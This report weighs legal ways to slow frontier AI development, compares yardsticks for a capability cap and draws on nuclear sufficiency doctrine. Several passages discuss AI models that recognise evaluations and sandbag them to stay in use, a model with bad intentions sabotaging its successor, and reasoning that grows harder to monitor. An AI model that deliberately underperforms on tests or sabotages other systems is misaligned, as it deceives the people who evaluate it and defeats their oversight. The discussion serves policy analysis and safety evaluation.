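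### Four ways to slow the frontier by law

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *Plan A*, published a more radical set of options, *How to pace the US frontier*, about a week after the employees' letter. It starts with rules that a government could adopt quickly and moves on to ones that would work better but need more preparation. The group calls the options tentative and recommends choosing either the compute shares or the time lag described below, not both.

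The simplest rule is a temporary stop on training new models. Companies would have to use all their compute for inference (running finished models) for outside customers, so they could keep earning money. They might stockpile training data for when the stop ends, and their engineers would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group therefore sees a stop as a way to gain time while the government sets up something better.

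Another proposal would require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. For example, a company might have to devote at least 70% to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including all training, experiments and AI researchers.

The real figure would be higher, because safety research also produces insights that improve capability. The group assumes this adds another 5%, for a total of 10%. If a company had previously spent half its compute on capability research, the rule would cut the effective amount to a fifth of its previous level. But the limit is a percentage, so it loosens as the company builds more data centres. If total compute doubled every year, the effective amount would return to its old level after about two years and four months, and better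 methods would produce more progress from the same compute. The group proposes that the government regularly measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress is too fast.

The rule would also make spending on compute a much less effective way to gain an advantage in research, though companies could still spend as much as they liked on chips. To gain one unit of compute for capability research, a company would have to build 20 and find customers for 14 of them. The group lists a government limit on the total supply of compute as an alternative, but does not recommend it here.

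Companies could cheat by labeling capability research as safety research, and regulators would struggle to tell them apart because much research is both. The group therefore proposes making companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the system works.

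Companies could also abuse the customer share, for instance by having a customer generate training data with a model and send it back. They would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors inside each company would check how it used its compute.

A time lag would slow AI research more directly. A company could use AI for research on new models only if that AI had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This resembles Amodei's waiting period but is at least three times as long. It would slow progress most when AI was contributing most to research, which is also when the AI Futures Project expects the greatest danger. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much should not mind the rule, since they would expect it to change little. The public would usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, and a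 model with bad intentions would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage its successor. But auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research, and any exception for safety work would bring back the labelling problem.

Ideally, the group would cap risk itself. Several independent assessors would have employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that its work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would combine their estimates and might require each company to stay below about 1% a month. A company could then continue at full speed when it had good evidence of safety. It could also lower its estimated risk by using a safer but less efficient design or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved, steps that the other rules would not reward.

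One percent a month is still an enormous risk. The group derives it from an assumption of three frontier companies and a total risk of about 40% during the most dangerous period, compared with 75% if nobody slowed down. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would have a combined risk of about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group offers the figure as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and does not suggest that it would be acceptable otherwise. Nobody can reliably estimate such risks, so a percentage ceiling would look more precise than it was.

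The group's members all agree that aggressive pacing should start once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some would start now. The group believes the government could already require pacing with almost no preparation, though some measures may need approval from Congress. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post questions this, because no existing federal statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The government would have to rely on general emergency and defence powers, which nobody has ever used to pace a technology, and the Supreme Court recently read one of the main emergency statutes narrowly. New legislation therefore looks safer for any lasting limit.

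### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed stricter limits than any of the companies. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

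A permanent ban removes the prize that American companies are racing for, whereas pacing only delays it. A ban also depends much more on definitions. A broad list of precursor traits could cover models that people already use, which is the objection in Reason's headline, while a narrow list could let companies come very close to superintelligence without breaking the law. On the day of the White House Accord, an executive order gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" for other reasons, but that is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and a definition that broad would be useless for a ban.

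Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reported. Casar has also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. That ban would be closer to Amodei's position, since Amodei calls it dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement. They disagree about the limited form of self-improvement that companies already practise, which Amodei would slow down and keep under human supervision.

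### Are the companies' limits a sales pitch?

Critics suspect that Anthropic's warnings are good for business. Its shares began trading on November 19, after a record flotation that raised $81 billion. Tech Trenches notes that the company had disclosed the training delay to investors in October as a business risk. After the flotation, Anthropic presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety, while releasing its new products on time. The shares rose nearly 16% on the day of the essay.

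Tech Trenches concedes that the rise is weak evidence, because a major index was adding the stock that day and index funds had to buy it. It also accepts that Anthropic probably did move the training run, since false statements to investors carry legal risks. Its better argument is that outsiders cannot check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when to resume. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety and which counts as capability. Amodei responds to the general charge by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and his proposed law would take some of these decisions away from Anthropic.

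Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, as arguing that regulating companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. This concern is fair for audits and licences, which cost small companies relatively more. It applies less to a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, which burdens the leader most because only the leader has to leave a model better than everyone else's unused.

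### Too weak or too strong?

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would constrain an unwilling company. He does not know how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He says that Anthropic already produces one safety document for California's law and another that it takes seriously, and that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Besides worrying about authoritarian states, Amodei argues against stopping AI development because its benefits are great and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain why Amodei believes safe development is possible, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

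Le Pogam thinks the plan is too strong. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The AI Futures Project takes a similar danger seriously in its own proposals. A government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and an assessor's bias would be hard to prove. Fixed compute shares are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every frontier company and leave less to judgement. But they slow safe and dangerous work alike, and gain most of their extra time early, when the group thinks time is less valuable. Risk assessments could therefore work better under a competent and honest government, but fixed shares should be used if the government might abuse its power.

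In response to the fear that domestic limits would help China, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The American lead is only four to eight months by its estimate, but Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods that catching up would take longer without new ones. Scher and colleagues' estimate for a halt by the United States alone was about half as long. Slowing down might preserve more of the lead if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to speed up again if China is about to overtake it, so it expects a domestic slowdown to gain a year at most.

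## What should the limit be measured in?

Most of the treaty designs count training compute, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, and Amodei's proposed law refers to capability thresholds. Regulators could also test for specific dangerous abilities. The choice matters because a limit reverses the usual incentives. Companies normally work hard for high benchmark scores because customers read them, but under a cap, a company with a high score could lose its permission to continue, so it would prefer to appear less capable.

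| Yardstick | What it measures | When developers know it | How they could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The calculation that goes into a model | Before training | Better methods, distillation, more compute at run time |
| Log-perplexity | How well the base model predicts text | During pretraining | More reinforcement learning, or training choices that make predictions look worse |
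| Capability index | General performance across many benchmarks | After post-training | Weak prompts and tools, deliberate failure |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Whether a model can do a named harmful task, or help someone do it | Mostly after post-training | The same, plus a convenient choice of tests |

### Training compute

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts by multiplying the number of chips, their speed in practice and the time they will run. An inspector can estimate it from the same figures without seeing the model. For instance, 10,000 H100 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would take about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

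Algorithmic progress loosens a compute cap every year. Suppose governments cap every training run at C, and methods improve by a factor a each year. After t years, the cap allows as much capability as a cap of

C × a^t

would have allowed at the start. Researchers call this quantity effective compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put a at about six. They compared the capability of frontier models with the compute used to train them, and estimated how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software.

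Miotti's plan and MIRI's draft both use a cap of 10^24 FLOP. With a = 6, that cap would be equivalent to 6 × 10^24 after one year, 3.6 × 10^25 after two and 2.2 × 10^26 after three. It would reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 in less than four years. Governments could compensate by lowering the cap about 14% a month, but after two years and seven months the cap would be down to 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. Without a limit on research like the one in MIRI's draft, inspectors would then have to look for very small clusters.

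California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP of training compute to define a frontier model, as the news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, and some took far less. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead, though it expects the lower figure to affect it more than most of its competitors.

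The disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A, for example, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption is weaker if frontier training fits into smaller clusters.

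Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods tripled effective compute in 2026. On that guess, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, matching it would still take about 10^26. And if a were 3 every year instead of 6, it would take just over six years for a cap of 10^24 to allow the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP. So the disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 would miss some frontier models, but a lower one could still be useful for a few years. Nobody knows what a would be under a cap. Having less compute for experiments should reduce it, but AI doing more of the research should raise it.

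A developer could also get round a compute cap without inventing anything. It could distil a stronger model, use that model's output as training data, or continue training an old model and count only the new training. It could also use more compute at run time. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this weakens laws that assume capability comes from pretraining. A rule can close some of these gaps by counting all the compute that contributed to a model's output, as Aguirre's does, but inspectors would then need to know the model's whole history.

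Even if the size of a single run does not matter much, companies still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. According to Ifeng, Anthropic thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. A limit on a company's total compute would therefore be harder to evade than a limit on each run.

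### Log-perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average, over a test text of N tokens, of how surprised the model was by the token that actually came:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the log-perplexity. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy, pretraining loss or simply loss.

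Developers can watch the loss fall during pretraining, so they would know when they were approaching a limit. They also know the loss before reinforcement learning begins.

In OpenAI's November 22 post, Pachocki argued for basing the limit on loss. On this view, pretraining creates a model's underlying intelligence, and later stages draw it out for particular purposes. Benchmarks get replaced, but loss has stayed informative for years. OpenAI measures loss on its internal code, which the models have not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively in steps. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and OpenAI's run of mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732.

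Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Before crossing the first limit, developers might have to find a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki, Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be.

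There may not be much time to choose a measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up anywhere from four to ten times. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

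### What loss leaves out

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. One is that companies cannot easily compare their loss figures, because they use different test texts and training data. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but Fable 5.2 isn't necessarily the better predictor.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.76 per token. If the first model's tokens average three bytes and the second's average four, the first scores 0.37 bits per byte and the second scores 0.27, so the second is the better predictor. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base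 model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. A shared limit would need a shared test like this one, on text that no developer had trained on.

Loss also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss values. A regulator can therefore measure loss precisely and still not know whether 0.72 or 0.65 is dangerous.

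The third weakness is that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, especially in step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, so a limit on loss would have captured very little of it.

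Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the floor is above zero. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining error, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 17%. Equal steps in loss may therefore mean larger and larger steps in intelligence as models approach the floor, which makes it hard to space a series of limits sensibly.

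### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most serious is the one about progress outside pretraining, and OpenAI's own models illustrate it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison, which uses a capability index that Anthropic maintains for internal use:

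| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding any model with a loss below 0.88 would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

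Barring GPT-4.5 is defensible if pretraining determines how capable developers can later make a model. In that case, GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3's base model, and OpenAI could have given it the same heavy reinforcement learning. A loss limit would restrict that potential. But allowing o3 is a real failure, because o3 was the more capable of the two systems as released.

Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to fake. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to target it. Towards the end of pretraining, developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which lowers the loss. A company could change this schedule, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. According to Ifeng, Kaplan thinks such changes could make the reported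 loss worse without weakening the finished model. Neither customers nor staff care about loss directly, so this would do the company almost no harm. To lower its index score, though, it would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

This argument is strong for models on sale but weaker for models used only internally, which matter most here, because a company loses no customers when those score badly. The company could show evaluators a low-effort version of a model and give its own researchers the full version. Kaplan would address this by having embedded evaluators test the internal models themselves.

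The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and intense training can amplify a mistake in any one environment's rewards. In Anthropic's automated audits, models with larger base models showed less misaligned behaviour (lower scores are better): 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

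Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 was the best of them at recognising when it was being tested. Kaplan calls the result preliminary. There is evidence on the other side too. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan also expects better models to make better monitors. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, so this objection should count for much less than the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5.

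### A capability index

An index measures what the finished model can do. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built on the method of Ho and colleagues. Their version combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It assumes that each model has one number for capability, c, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

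score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A computer then finds the values of c, d and s that best fit all the published scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link the tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

The curve also explains saturation, which happens when a test becomes too easy to tell good models apart. With s = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score rises to 88% at two units above that difficulty, 99.3% at five and 99.8% at six. The last two models differ by a full unit of capability, but the test can hardly distinguish them. Errors in the questions make this worse. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain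 errors, so roughly 93% is the most a model can score by answering correctly.

An index works only as long as somebody keeps adding harder tests, and those are getting expensive. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. They estimated that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues for a year, evaluators will need tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks, and they will have to pay people to do them for comparison. A cap can't rely on an index without a steady supply of such tests, because models will reach the top of the scale and stay there, however much they improve.

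The score is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the cap were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model had exceeded it. The measured trend also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four metrics. On the fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, the trend was steady.

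No regulator could use Anthropic's internal version, the source of Kaplan's scores, because one of the regulated companies would control the scale. It draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the online reference page *Epoch AI*. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal set-up but tested OpenAI's models as the public gets them. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5, which are both OpenAI models.

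Loss and the indices also diverged in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss improved suddenly, but that neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching break. Researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs, so some gain more than others from thinking for longer. If this hypothesis is right, loss cannot be converted into an index score at a fixed rate, and a loss limit that matched an index limit this year would not match it next year.

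### Deliberate underperformance and tests of dangerous abilities

Every test of a finished model gives only a minimum for its capability, because a model that fails may succeed under other conditions. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* forecasts separate results for agents with ordinary and with optimised software, tools and prompts, since these change what the same model achieves. A company that wanted a low score could optimise these badly, and it would be difficult to prove that it had done so on purpose. A model could also score below the limit in March and exceed it in June, after somebody wrote better software around it.

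Models may also underperform deliberately. Pachocki expects them to become more aware of when they are in training or under evaluation. A model that recognised a test and preferred to stay in use would have a reason to fail it. Evaluators call both kinds of deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It doesn't affect compute, and it mostly doesn't affect loss, since a base model just predicts text. But developers can distort the loss in the ways that Kaplan describes.

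Tests of specific dangerous abilities come closest of the four measures to what people fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind in which novices, some with access to the model and some without, attempt a simulation of the steps needed for a biological attack. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make and use biological weapons.

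The results are easier to act on than an index score, because a government can much more easily explain banning a model that helps novices make a pathogen than banning one that scores 155. But the trials are slow and imprecise. Suppose 50 novices work without the model and 10% succeed, while 25% of another 50 succeed with it. The estimated benefit is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 30. A company that wanted to show its model was harmless could run a small trial and report finding no significant effect.

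The tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Pachocki's strongest argument for a general measure is that the next models may have abilities that nobody is testing for.

### Which measures to combine

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of this research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These figures indicate how soon any cap will be out of date, though they cannot cap capability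 themselves.

The evidence supports a rule that stops a model if it crosses any one of several limits. The measures fail for different reasons, but most failures let through a model that is too strong. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and an index misses abilities that a model or its developer hides. A rule barring any model with a loss below 0.88 or an index score above 145 would have stopped both o3 and GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-4o and o1. The drawback is more false alarms. The rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 because of its potential, although it was weaker than o1, which the rule allowed.

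Within one country, companies could be required to report if they cross a low compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP. They would then track loss during pretraining as an early warning, and permission to use the finished model would depend on the index and the tests of dangerous abilities. Evaluators should run the tests themselves with the best tools available, and repeat them when those tools improve. To do this, they need access and the freedom to report what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

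Rival states are unlikely to give each other that kind of access. They will probably have to limit chips and compute, which inspectors can count without examining the model, and accept that such a limit loosens as methods improve. A treaty could lower the cap every year, with scientists from both sides revising the size of the cut as new capability scores come in. If the treaty assumed that methods improve sixfold a year and the true figure was tenfold, the cap would be almost five times too loose after three years.

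## How did states decide that they had enough weapons?

The argument for a capability cap borrows from the nuclear doctrine of sufficiency, which holds that a state needs only enough force for a defined purpose, however much its rival has. Under the strictest version, minimum deterrence, a state keeps only enough weapons to do unacceptable damage to an attacker. It doesn't plan to destroy the rival's arsenal or win a nuclear war, so in theory it can ignore how many weapons the rival builds. Several governments have adopted some form of sufficiency since the 1960s, and most of them later decided that they needed more weapons.

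### The arithmetic of minimum deterrence

To deter an attack, a state must be able to retaliate after absorbing it, which strategists call a second strike. Planners therefore count the weapons that would reach their targets after a surprise attack, which may be far fewer than the weapons in the arsenal. A state has enough when

N × s × p ≥ D

Here N is the number of weapons the state holds, s is the share that survives the rival's first strike, p is the share of the survivors that reaches the target, and D is the number that must arrive to deter the rival.

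Suppose a state needs 50 warheads to reach their targets after it has suffered a first strike. If 25% of its warheads survive the strike and 80% of those reach their targets, it needs 50 / (0.25 × 0.8) = 250 warheads. If the survival rate falls by half, to 12.5%, it needs 500 for the same purpose.

| Share that survives | Share that gets through | Warheads needed for 50 to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 79 |
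| 25% | 80% | 250 |
| 12.5% | 80% | 500 |
| 25% | 40% | 500 |
| 12.5% | 40% | 1,000 |

Cities don't move, so the set of targets is roughly constant, as Leitenberg (2026) notes, and D changes slowly. The problem is s and p, which the rival can change.

More accurate enemy missiles reduce s, the share of a state's warheads that survives a first strike. Suppose the state keeps its 250 warheads on single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and the rival aims two warheads at each silo. If each of the rival's warheads has a 50% chance of destroying its silo, a quarter of the missiles survive (0.5²). If better guidance raises that chance to 65%, only about 12% survive (0.35²), and the state needs about 510 missiles to have as many left after an attack. The rival then needs 1,020 warheads instead of 500 to aim two at each silo. It can add them fairly cheaply by putting several on each missile,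 and the state then has to build more missiles again.

A state would need far fewer missiles if its rival's warheads were limited. If the rival were limited to 500 warheads, it could not aim two at every silo once the state had more than 250 silos, and the state would need about 306 missiles instead of 510.

Missile defence reduces p, and it matters most after a first strike. A system that can shoot down 50 warheads would stop a fifth of an all-out attack with 250. If a surprise attack had left the other side with only 62 warheads to retaliate with, the same system would stop four-fifths of them, and 12 would arrive. The system would therefore help a country far more if it attacked first than if it was attacked first, so a rival has reason to see it as preparation for war.

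A state can protect s, the share of its weapons that would survive an attack, by hiding them, for instance in submarines. If 80% survive, 79 warheads are enough in this example. All nine nuclear-armed states want a second strike that their rivals' improvements cannot threaten. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) calls this perhaps the most important reason they keep modernising their arsenals.

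### How the United States chose its numbers

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, defined enough as "assured destruction", the ability to do unacceptable damage to an aggressor even after a surprise attack. His department had to decide how much damage was unacceptable, which depends on what the other side's leaders would find unbearable. It settled on killing 20–25% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. *Editorial Note*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, draws on a book by two of McNamara's former officials, who described this standard as his judgement, which the president and Congress accepted.

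The officials' office calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. Using 200 warheads would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industry. The second hundred added much less damage than the first, and further increases would add even less for the money.

In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) gave a larger figure of 400 warheads, which he said would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 warheads, so no more than 18% of them had to reach their targets. The whole US stockpile, including short-range weapons and those in storage, was then about 31,000.

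Caution explains part of the gap. McNamara wanted to plan for the worst plausible case, and his staff gave bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each enough warheads to deliver 400 megatons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. Any one of the three could deliver that amount if the other two failed. Part of the gap was also political. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, as saying that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find that number "acceptably large", and that McNamara could not show it was strategically necessary. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. William Kaufmann, who advised McNamara, later called assured destruction mainly a way to fend off the Air Force.

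The doctrine restrained the build-up but didn't determine where it stopped. McNamara first set the standard at destroying 25–30% of the population and two-thirds of industry, then lowered it without any evidence that Soviet leaders had become easier to deter. Bundy argued in 1969 that any leader would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder, and ten on ten cities as a disaster beyond history. If ten bombs are enough to deter an attack, the state in the earlier example needs 50 warheads instead of 250.

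### Nixon's sufficiency

Richard Nixon became president in 1969, as the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles. He wanted an agreement with Moscow to limit them, but many of his supporters wanted to keep American superiority. "Strategic sufficiency" was a way to calm them while he negotiated, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). *National Security Decision Memorandum 16* (1969) set four criteria:

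- The United States should be highly confident that its second strike would deter a surprise attack.
- The Soviet Union should have no incentive to strike first in a crisis.
- The Soviet Union should not be able to do significantly more damage to the United States than it would suffer itself.
- American defences should keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

Only the second-strike criterion follows directly from the arithmetic of minimum deterrence. The relative-damage criterion compares the two sides, so a Soviet build-up could require an American one even if the American second strike was safe. Nixon acknowledged in *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency* that sufficiency was "in part a political concept".

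Even so, it let the United States accept having fewer intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union, which it had previously resisted. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had 1,440 to America's 1,054. Time's *Nixon's World* reports that Nixon thought small numerical advantages now had little military relevance and that trying to gain large ones would start a pointless arms race.

### Why the superpowers limited defences

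At a White House press conference in March 1969, Nixon announced that he would substantially change Sentinel, a planned missile defence for American cities. The new version, Safeguard, would mainly protect missile silos. In the formula, defending silos raises a state's own s, whereas defending cities lowers its rival's p. The rival can respond to a defence of cities by adding warheads. This is one reason McNamara's analysts had found that deaths would be very high whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or 52.

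The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned both superpowers from defending their whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. With so few interceptors facing thousands of warheads, each side knew that nearly all of its warheads that survived a first strike would get through, so neither had to build more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

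But the ABM Treaty did nothing to protect missile silos from attack. The threat to silos came from warheads, and the companion agreement, SALT I, did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. It only froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Both sides fitted their missiles with multiple warheads and made them more accurate, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. The negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because they were easy to count from satellites.

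### Gorbachev's reasonable sufficiency

Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, adopted the phrase "reasonable sufficiency" in 1986 for both nuclear and conventional forces. Soviet civilian analysts took it to mean that the country could cut some forces without waiting for the West. Many generals thought what counted as enough still depended on what NATO had.

Missile defence soon became an obstacle to disarmament. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, but that the talks broke down over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles. The Soviets were concerned because a shield that stops 50 warheads could block the retaliation of a country that has cut its arsenal to 100, though it hardly matters to a country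 with 10,000.

In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on the shield as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty that followed that year eliminated the whole category, and the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its army by 500,000 soldiers without asking for anything in return. The START I treaty of 1991 then required large cuts in long-range weapons.

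This is the best example of a superpower acting on a doctrine of sufficiency, because Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts. But the Soviet economy was in serious trouble and he badly needed to reduce military spending, so it is hard to say how much the doctrine would have achieved without that pressure.

### Smaller arsenals that are now growing

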